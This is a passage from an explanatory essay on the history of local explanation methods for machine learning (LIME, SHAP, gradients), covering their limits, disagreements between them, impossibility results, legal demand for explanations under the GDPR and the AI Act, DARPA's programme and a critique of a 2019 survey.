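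*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing the scores exactly is NP-hard, so in practice people approximate them. Kernel SHAP fits the regression above to a sample of variants, and it needed fewer model queries than the Ljubljana sampling method for similar accuracy. Like that method, it usually fills in unknown features from other data as if the features were independent. Tree SHAP is a later version for models made of decision trees.

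### Free software

Ribeiro and colleagues put the code for their LIME experiments online around the time Zilke could obtain only one old rule-extraction program. In June 2016 they also demonstrated LIME at a computational linguistics conference. Lundberg and Lee released SHAP as free software too. Someone with almost any type of trained model could now get an explanation without first writing code for the method.

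In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), Belle and Papantonis called SHAP an industry standard but thought that data scientists often fell back on it because they did not know the alternatives. Das and Rad, in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), reported significant research interest in methods that explain any existing network from outside, and listed free packages with considerable user support. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes SHAP as very time-consuming but one of the most used approaches, especially in biology and medicine. An undated personal wiki lists 32,532 citations for Lundberg and Lee's paper and 21,085 for Ribeiro and colleagues', though citations reflect interest among researchers rather than how many people run the software.

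For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. All of them used local methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work, and 22 almost always applied several to the same prediction. The researchers chose people who regularly used explanation tools, so the interviews can't show how common such people are.

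Most of these users were not the people affected by a decision. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. A developer who wants to know why a model got one case wrong has as good a reason for a local explanation as a customer turned down by a bank.

### The choice of neighbourhood

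LIME's answer depends on the width of the chosen neighbourhood. In the three-word review, "good" has a weight of −0.16 when each removed word divides a variant's weight by four. If all eight variants count equally, the weight of "good" becomes +0.05. Its sign flips at the point where each removal cuts the variant's weight by a quarter. Both results are calculated correctly, but a user normally sees only one and cannot tell that the other was possible.

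Random sampling can also produce different weights in two runs on the same case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues reply that the distance weights make the method fairly robust to sampling noise, and that one can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies and show the result to the user. Drawing more copies also reduces the noise. But none of this determines how wide the neighbourhood should be. A linear model usually fits a narrow neighbourhood more easily, so choosing the width by the quality of the fit would tend to favour explanations that apply to almost no other inputs.

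### Deception and disagreement

Both LIME and SHAP test a model on inputs that may not resemble any real case, such as a photograph with half its patches grey or an applicant with an impossible combination of age and employment history. Someone who wanted to hide a model's bias could build the model to behave fairly on such inputs and unfairly on real ones. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that both methods can produce misleading explanations of such models, and Krishna and colleagues cite that work as evidence that explanations can be used for "fair washing", making an unfair model look fair.

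The attack requires a dishonest model owner, so it matters a great deal for an outside audit but hardly at all for a developer debugging her own model. The same attack would presumably have worked on TREPAN's artificial inputs, so it isn't specific to local methods.

The methods also contradict each other on models that were not designed to mislead. Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews, 21 had often run into this. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues measured such conflicts for six methods on tables, text and images. One table held seven features for each of 4,937 defendants. A commercial system used in American courts, COMPAS, had rated each defendant as likely or unlikely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features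 in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

One measure of agreement is the share of top-five features that two methods have in common, but with only seven features to choose from, two random choices of five would share 71% on average. The result is clearer for a classifier of news stories, where most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

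LIME's −0.16 and SHAP's +0.05 for "good" are both correct, because the two methods measure different things. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that one can't compare the methods' raw values directly, but they still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered and in which direction. Knowing that the methods measure different things doesn't help much if people don't know which measure they need. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of responses gave an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or admitted to having none.

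### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer from feature scores how the model would respond to a change in the input. Their main theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output on some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorem applies to SHAP and to Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the path from a baseline input to the actual one, but not to LIME or the plain gradient.

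Suppose a user wants to tell from the score whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct answer for the worst rising model, and the sensitivity the same for the worst falling model. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for any rule the user might apply to the scores. Tossing a coin already reaches 1. The conditions are mild: some of the baseline data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include certain simple functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks are.

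A case with one feature shows why. Let the input be 0, the baseline be the single point 1, and take two models that both output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline. The first rises with slope 1 until x = 0.2 and then drops in a straight line to −1. The second falls with slope −1 until x = 0.2 and then continues down to −1. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 0 − (−1) = 1 for both models, even though a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. This difference near 0 doesn't affect the score because the first model's larger drop after 0.2 cancels it out.

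Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They checked whether the methods could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets.

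The main theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't apply when a user knows that a model is nearly linear. A defender of SHAP can also say that it was designed to divide a prediction among features, not to forecast changes. That defence is weaker because people don't always use SHAP that way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

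*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody expects a linear explanation to capture a highly non-linear model. This criticism seems unfair, since the counterexamples in the earlier proof need only a few straight pieces, like the two above. The paper also proves that linear explanations fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features together.

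To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing it directly by changing the relevant features many times and recording the output. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works for a ten-pixel watermark but not for a whole photograph.

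### Wrong one time in ten

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining black box models at all. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it in any case. If it always agreed, it could replace the black box.

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model meant to replicate most of a black box's behaviour, which describes TREPAN better than it describes LIME. A local explanation is more accurate at the case itself but less accurate for the changes a user might want to consider. For the empty review, for example, the linear model predicted 0.95 and the classifier 0.50. This argument doesn't apply to an exact gradient, because a gradient doesn't imitate the model. Rudin's objection to heatmaps is that they leave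 out too much. In her example, the heatmap for why a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the heatmap for why the same picture shows a flute.

She also points out that matching predictions don't prove that two models work the same way. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American court data, so a surrogate that uses race could closely match the predictions of a model that doesn't use it. ProPublica reporters fitted such a surrogate to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but in her view their analysis could not establish that.

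Her alternative is to use readable models from the start. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates her proposal that people should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives only if they can show that no readable model is about as accurate.

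This argument is persuasive for tables with meaningful columns, where whole-model surrogates also worked best, but less so for text and images. Ribeiro and colleagues had already objected that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make such networks somewhat readable without losing accuracy.

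### From many predictions back to the model

Ribeiro and colleagues didn't think one explanation was enough to judge a model. Their method SP-LIME chooses a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features. It rates each feature's importance by the square root of its summed absolute weights over all explanations, then repeatedly adds the case whose explanation has the highest total importance among features not yet covered.

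Suppose three messages have the explanations {"posting", "host"}, {"posting"} and {"god"}, with every weight equal to 1. "Posting" has an importance of √2, or about 1.41, and the other words have 1 each. SP-LIME picks the first message, which covers 2.41, and then the third, which adds 1, because the second would add nothing. Choosing messages one at a time in this way always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

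People picked the better of the two SVMs more often when they saw cases chosen by SP-LIME than when they saw random ones. In another experiment, online workers looked at ten explanations at a time and marked words that the worse SVM should ignore. After three rounds, just under 11 minutes in total, they had removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random cases. The retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

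With SP-LIME, readers still have to work out the general pattern from examples. The method also needs features that mean the same thing in every case, as words roughly do. Ribeiro and colleagues had no version for images, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

SHAP values are easier to combine, since every case has a score for every feature. A common summary averages their absolute values across cases. In the two-feature model σ(4·x₁·x₂), with inputs of 1 or −1, both features score about 0.24 when the signs agree and −0.24 when they differ. The plain averages are zero, like those of the gradients. The average absolute values are about 0.24 for both features, which correctly shows that both matter but not how they affect the output.

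If one plots the score of x₁ against x₁ and colours each point by x₂, the two colours swap between the left and right sides, and a reader can see that the signs have to match. But for parity on twenty features, every score is about 0.024 or −0.024, and its sign depends on all twenty values at once, so a plot of any two features would show the colours evenly mixed.

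## The GDPR and DARPA's programme: demand for reasons about single decisions

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a programme on explainable AI that August. These are the two most likely government causes of the rise of local methods, but the demand for reasons about single decisions is at least forty years older than either. Government demand is a common explanation for the rise of these methods. Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2023), for example, write in *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* that regulation has made tools for explaining complex models an urgent necessity.

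### Reasons for refusing credit

In 1976 the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to let people who are refused credit learn the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, these must be the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it affected the decision.

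The commentary also describes how to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scorecard, a model that awards points for each factor and adds them up. One accepted way is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, 40 for length of residence and 10 for recent loan applications, and the averages are 35, 42 and 30. The shortfalls are 15, 2 and 20, so the notice would list recent loan applications first and income second.

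These shortfalls are feature scores for a single prediction. With their signs reversed, they are also SHAP values, if one fills in unknown factors from the other applicants' data. In a model that only adds up points, revealing a factor changes the expected total by the same amount regardless of which factors were revealed before it. The values −15, −2 and −20 add up to −37, the difference between this applicant's 70 points and the average of 107.

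US law required lenders to give something very like local feature relevance throughout the years when researchers were mostly extracting rules, but it doesn't seem to have changed what they worked on. This is probably because lenders generally used linear models, for which finding the reasons for a decision takes a few subtractions. Such a law creates a research problem only when lenders want to use models whose decisions are hard to explain. European bank supervision had a more visible effect on research, but it gave people a reason to extract rules from whole SVMs rather than to explain single decisions.

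### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

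Articles 13 to 15 require the company to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, both when it obtains their data (Articles 13 and 14) and when they ask (Article 15).

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only Recital 71, in the preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding in themselves.

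### Two readings of the law

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, claimed that the GDPR would in effect give people a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them, which would be a local explanation. But they also wrote that an adequate explanation must at least show how the input features relate to predictions, so that a reader can tell which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to applicants from a minority. Those questions are about the whole model, and a gradient for one applicant would not answer them.

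In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. Articles 13 and 14 apply before the company has made any decision, so the information can't include the reasons for one, and Article 15 uses the same words. They add that an earlier draft included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, which the legislators seem to have left out on purpose.

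A lender can explain its model in general, by telling every applicant that missed payments lower the score, or explain a single decision, by telling one applicant that two missed payments last year led to her refusal. The GDPR, as Wachter and her colleagues read it, would if anything have favoured model simplification, because a small tree that imitates the lender's model describes that model's general logic, while a LIME explanation covers only one decision.

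Other lawyers took positions in between. Edwards and Veale (*Enslaving the Algorithm*, 2018) described Article 22 as mainly a right to stop a decision unless a human reviews it. They doubted that the article and recital together firmly established a right to explanation in any circumstances, and expected national interpretations to differ. Selbst and Powles (*Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, 2017) agreed that no single provision creates the right, but argued that Articles 13 to 15 make it more than an illusion.

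In 2017, lawyers disagreed about which kind of explanation the GDPR called for, so it gave researchers no clear guidance on which kind to develop. The dispute did lead to work on one local method. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Martens and his colleagues had described much the same idea in 2008 as "inverse classification", so the GDPR led to a new use for an existing idea.

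### The judgment of 2025

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what Article 15 of the GDPR requires, nearly nine years after the EU adopted the regulation. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

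An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the woman should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data are given the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. This settles the main dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who thought the law covered only the mechanism's general logic. The company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because people couldn't readily understand either. The company must give an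 explanation even if the model is complex. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation does this directly. SHAP scores are a poorer fit because, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed, they may not reveal whether a change would help. An extracted tree might be acceptable where it agrees with the model, but where the two disagree about an applicant, it would not describe the procedure the company actually applied. The Court did not rule on any of these methods, so lower courts may see them differently.

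### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a more explicit right to an explanation. Article 86 covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or assessing credit. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

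This wording calls for an explanation of one decision but does not specify what form it should take. A few sentences naming the main factors could be enough, and so could a counterfactual explanation. A heatmap or a table of scores would probably need some accompanying text to count as clear. A general description of the model would not be enough by itself, because it does not cover the individual decision.

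Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it's unclear how much people can use it before those duties apply.

The same act also calls for explanations of whole models. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) compares the technical documentation that the draft act required for high-risk systems to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which describes dosage and side effects for everyone who takes it. European law therefore calls for both general descriptions for regulators and users and reasons for single decisions for the people affected.

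### DARPA's programme

DARPA's call for proposals, dated 10 August 2016, is about a different audience, the people who work with AI systems. One example is an intelligence analyst who needs reasons for a single recommendation from an algorithm to decide whether to follow it up. Another is an operator who tests autonomous vehicles and needs to know how they will behave in new situations to decide how to use them on future missions.

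DARPA therefore asked for both kinds of explanation in its call. It treated local explanation as a first step, describing the ability to explain individual decisions as "the most basic capability". It considered explaining the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model more advanced, and helping users to correct mistakes the most sophisticated.

DARPA's call suggested that researchers could modify deep networks to learn features that are easier to explain, develop other models that are readable from the start, or experiment on a black box to infer an approximate, explainable model. TREPAN fits the description of the third strategy, "model induction", quite exactly, but the call's example is LIME, a local method. So by 2016, even a description of simplification could use a local method as its example.

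In a presentation to prospective applicants, DARPA announced 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. It chose 11, plus one team to study the psychology of explanation, and they began work in May 2017. At those rates, the 11 teams would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. Charles River Analytics, which led one of them, valued its contract at close to $8 million, the top of the range for one team over four years.

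DARPA does not seem to have published a count of local and whole-model projects, but Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe all 11. Sorting them by the explanations they were meant to give produces this division:

| What the project explains | Lead organisations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly single answers or actions | UC Berkeley, UCLA, SRI International, Raytheon BBN | 4 |
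| Single decisions and the whole model | Charles River Analytics, Oregon State, PARC, Carnegie Mellon, UT Dallas, Rutgers | 6 |
| Mainly the whole model | Texas A&M | 1 |

By this count, 10 of the 11 explained single decisions and 7 described the model as a whole. Some placements are debatable. Texas A&M trained shallow models to mimic deep ones, which is model simplification, but it also planned to show heatmaps of predictive features. Charles River built a causal model of a network by adding and removing concepts, then used that model to explain individual predictions.

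The programme supported local explanation more than it supported feature scores. Raytheon BBN used gradient-based heatmaps, and Oregon State planned to use similar maps for game-playing agents. But many of the explanations were sentences, examples or diagrams, and several teams built new models that were easier to explain instead of explaining existing ones after training. DARPA's funding can therefore help explain why work on single decisions increased, but it explains much less about why so much of that work produced scores.

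### The test by dates

If law or funding had started the move to local explanation, the first local methods should have come afterwards. Mostly they came before:

| Date | Law and funding | Local methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | US right to reasons for credit refusals | |
| 1995 | EU Data Protection Directive | |
| 2008–2010 | | Leaving features out; gradients of kernel models |
| 2013 | | Gradients and grey squares for deep networks |
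| 2015 | | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| February 2016 | | LIME |
| April 2016 | EU adopts the GDPR | |
| August 2016 | DARPA's call | |
| 2017 | DARPA's projects begin | SHAP |
| May 2018 | GDPR applies | |

The 1995 directive already gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated decisions. Goodman and Flaxman note that the GDPR on the surface only reaffirms that right, although its fines are far larger, at up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue. But the directive and the US credit rule were both in force when work on rule extraction was at its peak. If either had been enough to produce local methods, those methods would probably have appeared in the 1990s and addressed lenders' problems. Instead, researchers working on local methods from 2008 to 2010 wrote about chemists choosing compounds and doctors treating patients.

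The table is less decisive about whether the GDPR prompted LIME. LIME appeared two months before the EU adopted the GDPR, but researchers could have anticipated the law since 2012, when the European Commission published its first proposal. That anticipation can't explain the kernel methods. DARPA can't have prompted LIME or the first heatmaps for deep networks either, since its call cites LIME and the work of Zeiler and Fergus as promising examples.

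By 2022, most research on explainable AI focused on local explanations, according to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022). DARPA funded some of that work, and the paper on counterfactual explanations has the GDPR in its title. But deep networks were spreading in the same years, and LIME and SHAP had become free to download, so the dates alone cannot show how much of the growth in local methods after 2016 was due to law and funding. A better test would compare credit scoring with a field such as chemistry, where nobody has a right to an explanation of a prediction about a molecule. If local methods spread just as fast in chemistry, the GDPR probably made little difference.

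## The 2019 survey that reported the shift

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues gave the clearest statement that researchers moved from simplification to local methods, in a survey of about 400 publications. The survey appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in *Information Fusion* in 2020. It makes one claim about SVMs and another about deep networks, and the papers it lists support one claim better than the other.

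### What the survey claims

For SVMs, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that local explanations "have started to take some weight", and that methods based on simplification are on average much older. They don't say that local methods had overtaken simplification. They still considered simplification the prominent approach for the other models they had discussed up to that point in the survey.

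The survey's stronger claim is that, for deep networks, local explanations and feature relevance are "increasingly the most adopted methods". "Adopted" seems to mean adopted by researchers who publish papers, because the claim comes with no figures on who uses which methods. Neither claim comes with yearly counts.

The claim about SVMs describes only a change in scope, while the claim about deep networks also describes a change in form.

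A table in the survey lists the kinds of explanation that each model usually needs:

| Model | Usual explanations |
|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | Simplification, feature relevance |
| SVMs | Simplification, local explanations |
| Multi-layer networks | Simplification, feature relevance, visualisation |
| Convolutional networks | Feature relevance, visualisation |
| Recurrent networks | Feature relevance |

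The survey still lists simplification for ordinary multi-layer networks. It omits simplification only for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. If the number of layers alone explained the omission, we would expect simplification to be missing for ordinary multi-layer networks too.

### Three reasons for three different things

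Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that feature relevance is popular for multi-layer networks because simplification gets more complex as the number of layers increases. They mention DeepRED as one of very few attempts to simplify networks with several hidden layers. Experiments with DeepRED and ECLAIRE suggest that this reason holds for methods that merge rules from layer to layer, but not for methods that only query the network.

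The survey also found no work on explaining SVMs dated after 2017, and it cautiously suggests two possible reasons. Deep learning may have spread to almost every discipline, or SVMs may already be so well understood that it is hard to improve on existing work. Neither reason explains why SVM explanations became more local while people were still working on them, and the survey does not explain that shift.

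The second of these reasons is also weak, because the decline in research did not help rule extraction handle large numbers of features. The research had not quite stopped either, as the 2018 paper by Kauffmann and colleagues shows.

In the survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also call the internal relations of convolutional networks extremely complex, but think these networks are easier to explain than other models because people are good at understanding visual data. This reason concerns the input and the reader, not depth. It supports the idea that heatmaps succeeded because people could look at them, though the survey doesn't present it as a cause of the shift.

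### Which SVM papers are local

The survey sorts its literature into a large tree of models and kinds of explanation. Barredo Arrieta (2021), in *On the Design, Implementation and Application of Novel Multi-disciplinary Techniques*, his doctoral thesis, includes a version of this tree with 17 papers under SVMs. None of them is under "local explanations", because the SVM branch has no such heading. Matching the entries with the survey's reference list gives these dates:

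| Heading | Papers | Years | Average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification by rules | 9 | 2002–2008 | 2006 |
| Other simplification | 3 | 2000–2005 | 2002 |
| Feature relevance | 2 | 2013, 2015 | 2014 |
| Visualisation | 3 | 2005–2011 | 2008 |

(The survey dates Barakat and Diederich's eclectic method to 2008. With 2005, the year used above, the average for rules would be 2005.)

The three papers in the second row hardly count as simplification in the usual sense, because none of them produces a simpler model that imitates a trained one. Two interpret the SVM as a kind of Bayesian model, and the third gives a geometrical account of SVMs with unusual kernels.

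Any local papers are in the last two rows, and only one paper there clearly explains single predictions. In *Interpreting individual classifications of hierarchical networks* (2013), Landecker and colleagues treat a part of the input as important if it mattered to the units it feeds and those units mattered to the classification. Their method displays the result as a heatmap, much as layer-wise relevance propagation did two years later.

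Two more papers are debatable. Rosenbaum and colleagues coloured the atoms of a molecule by the weights of a linear SVM to help chemists modify compounds. Each picture shows one molecule, but the weights are the same for every molecule. Jakulin and colleagues drew nomograms, diagrams with a scale for every feature. A nomogram describes the whole model, but a reader can also find one patient's values on the scales and work out the prediction. The other two papers are about the model as a whole. One visualises which inputs are related to the output, and the other proposes a statistic for finding patterns in brain scans.

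The survey's claim about SVMs rests on one to three papers. If only Landecker's paper counts, local explanation is about seven years newer than rule extraction, and if all three count, it is about four years newer. The direction is right in both cases, but "on average" suggests a larger sample.

Including work that the taxonomy places elsewhere makes the claim look stronger. The taxonomy lists the kernel gradients of Baehrens and colleagues among methods for any model. It lists layer-wise relevance propagation among methods for convolutional networks, although that method was also used to explain SVMs in the 2015 paper. Together with Landecker's paper, these date on average from about 2013, seven years after the work on rules. The gap still looks clearer than it was, because the SVM branch omits some later work on rules, such as ALBA in 2009 and the credit-scoring paper of 2012.

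The most recent of the 17 papers is from 2015. The survey is therefore correct that none is dated after 2017, but work on SVMs in its sample ended earlier than that date suggests.

The 2020 systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes seven methods for SVMs, including two local ones that the survey missed. One reports the support vectors that most influenced a classification, which gives the reader similar cases from the same class. The other calculates which features of a case would have to change, and by how much, to put it exactly on the boundary. Only two of the seven produce rules, and the other three are mainly visual. A count of seven is no better than a count of 17 for establishing a trend, but it shows how much the result depends on who collects the papers.

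### Deep networks in the same taxonomy

In the taxonomy in Barredo Arrieta's thesis, simplification is the largest category for ordinary multi-layer networks, with 20 papers, compared with six on feature relevance and two on local explanations. But for convolutional networks, the taxonomy lists only one paper on simplification and 14 on feature relevance or visualisation.

At least twelve of the 20 papers on simplification appeared before 2005 and deal largely with small networks. These include the methods of Fu and of Towell and Shavlik. At least six of the 20 appeared in 2015 or later. One of these, by Hinton and colleagues, describes compressing a group of networks into a single network, which is simpler but no more readable. At least four of the six papers on feature relevance are from 2016 or 2017. For recent work on multi-layer networks, the taxonomy therefore lists about as many papers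 on simplification as on feature relevance, which gives little support to the view that relevance had become the usual choice.

The claim about deep networks therefore depends heavily on image classifiers, and not all of the 14 papers on those use local methods. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide this research into work that traces an output back to the parts of the input that mattered, and work that examines what the intermediate layers respond to in general, not necessarily for any specific input. The second kind describes the network as a whole, using pictures instead of rules.

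These counts fit the survey's remark about visual data better than its remark about layers. A multi-layer network for tables and a convolutional network for photographs can be equally deep, but rules suit only the first. But a fair test would have to compare networks of the same depth on tables and on images, which a taxonomy can't do. Researchers may simply have worked on images more often once deep networks became good at recognising them.

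Tree ensembles are also hard to reconcile with the argument from depth. They have no layers of units, yet the taxonomy lists four papers on feature relevance for them and three on simplification. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest that few people work on simplifying ensembles because the existing techniques are good enough, or because techniques that work on any model are already sufficient. In either case, a method could become less common in the literature without having failed.

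### Simplification for any model

The survey's section on model-agnostic methods, which work with any model because they only query it, seems to contradict the rest. In this section, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that rule extraction prevails. They say simplification is clearly popular and expect it to remain central. They find this unsurprising, since rules have long been used to explain other models and a method without access to a model's internals has few alternatives.

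The survey supports its claim that simplification is popular by saying that it coincides with the most recent literature, "including techniques such as LIME or G-REX". Both examples are odd. G-REX, which searches for rules by a process modelled on evolution, dates from the 2000s. LIME is recent, but it explains single predictions, so it is as much evidence for the shift to local methods as against it.

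The survey has better examples. In 2018 Tan and colleagues published a method for auditing commercial risk scores by training a readable model, or surrogate, to imitate them. They also published a statistical test for whether the auditor's data lack important features that the original model used. An auditor wants to understand the whole scoring system, and a surrogate is still a natural way to do that. Bastani and colleagues (2017) also fitted a readable model to an entire black box.

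The survey's claim that rule extraction prevails is doubtful. Its taxonomy lists 19 model-agnostic papers under simplification and 17 under feature relevance, which fits the survey's other statement that the two groups are similar in size. Only 17 of the simplification papers fall under rules or trees, and these include LIME, which the taxonomy classifies as a "rule-based learner" although it fits a linear model. Removing LIME and two of its variants leaves 14 papers on rules or trees, fewer than the 17 on feature relevance.

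The survey also classifies local surrogates inconsistently. It lists LIME under both simplification and local explanations, but it lists a version of LIME for music only under simplification, even though that version has "local" in its title. LORE, a method from 2018, appears only under local explanations. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe LORE as following much the same procedure as LIME but fitting a decision tree instead of a linear model, so any reason for putting LIME under simplification also applies to LORE.

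### Fewer papers or a smaller share

These model-agnostic papers can be used to test whether simplification papers became fewer or only made up a smaller share of the total. The table sorts them by the dates in the survey's reference list. "LIME group" means LIME and the two variants the survey names alongside it. The other simplification papers all appear to deal with whole models.

| Published | Other simplification | LIME group | Other local explanations | Feature relevance |
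|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–1999 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000–2009 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2015–2019 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

(Two of the three oldest entries seem to be versions of Craven's thesis. Two papers appear in both of the last columns, those by Baehrens and colleagues and by Lundberg and Lee.)

By this count, the number of papers on whole-model simplification rose from six in ten years to seven in five, but their share fell. In the 2000s, six of the seven papers on either simplification or local explanation (86%) dealt with the whole model. From 2015 on, seven of 16 (44%) did, if the LIME group counts as local. If that group counts as simplification, the share is ten of 16 (63%), and counting LORE as simplification too would raise it to 69%.

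Moving three of the 16 papers from one category to the other changes whether simplification or local methods have the majority. The higher figures for simplification come from confusing an explanation's scope with its form. LIME explains one prediction, so it counts as local in a comparison of whole-model and local explanation, and 44% is the right figure for simplification.

LIME is hard to classify only when surrogates are compared with scores, because it produces both. The choice matters less here, because surrogates lose their majority either way. From 2015 on, there are ten papers on simplification, including the LIME group, and twelve on feature relevance, so surrogates make up 45%. If the LIME group counts as scores instead, surrogates make up 32%. The taxonomy has no feature relevance papers from before 2010.

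These numbers are small, and the survey's papers weren't a random sample. Surveys tend to include recent work, so the rise from six to seven doesn't prove that whole-model simplification was growing across the field. The shares are probably more reliable, since a preference for recent papers should affect both kinds of method, but choosing a handful of different papers would still change them noticeably.

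El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from neural networks, which covers one part of the field over a longer period. They found a decline after the 1990s and a recent recovery. How one classifies LIME hardly affects either finding, because the review covers methods that produce rules and LIME produces linear models.

Anchors, a later method by LIME's creators, presents a similar problem. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it among their search-based methods, which they describe as explaining the whole network, while Barredo Arrieta puts it under local explanations. Correcting this would barely change the total, leaving at most four local methods among the review's 81.

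The decline in rule extraction began when few local methods existed to replace it. Some of the effort may have moved to SVMs, since all nine papers on rules in the survey's SVM branch date from 2002 to 2008. If so, rule extraction as a whole declined less than the low point for neural networks suggests. The later recovery happened while heatmaps, LIME and SHAP were spreading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that local methods simply displaced rules.

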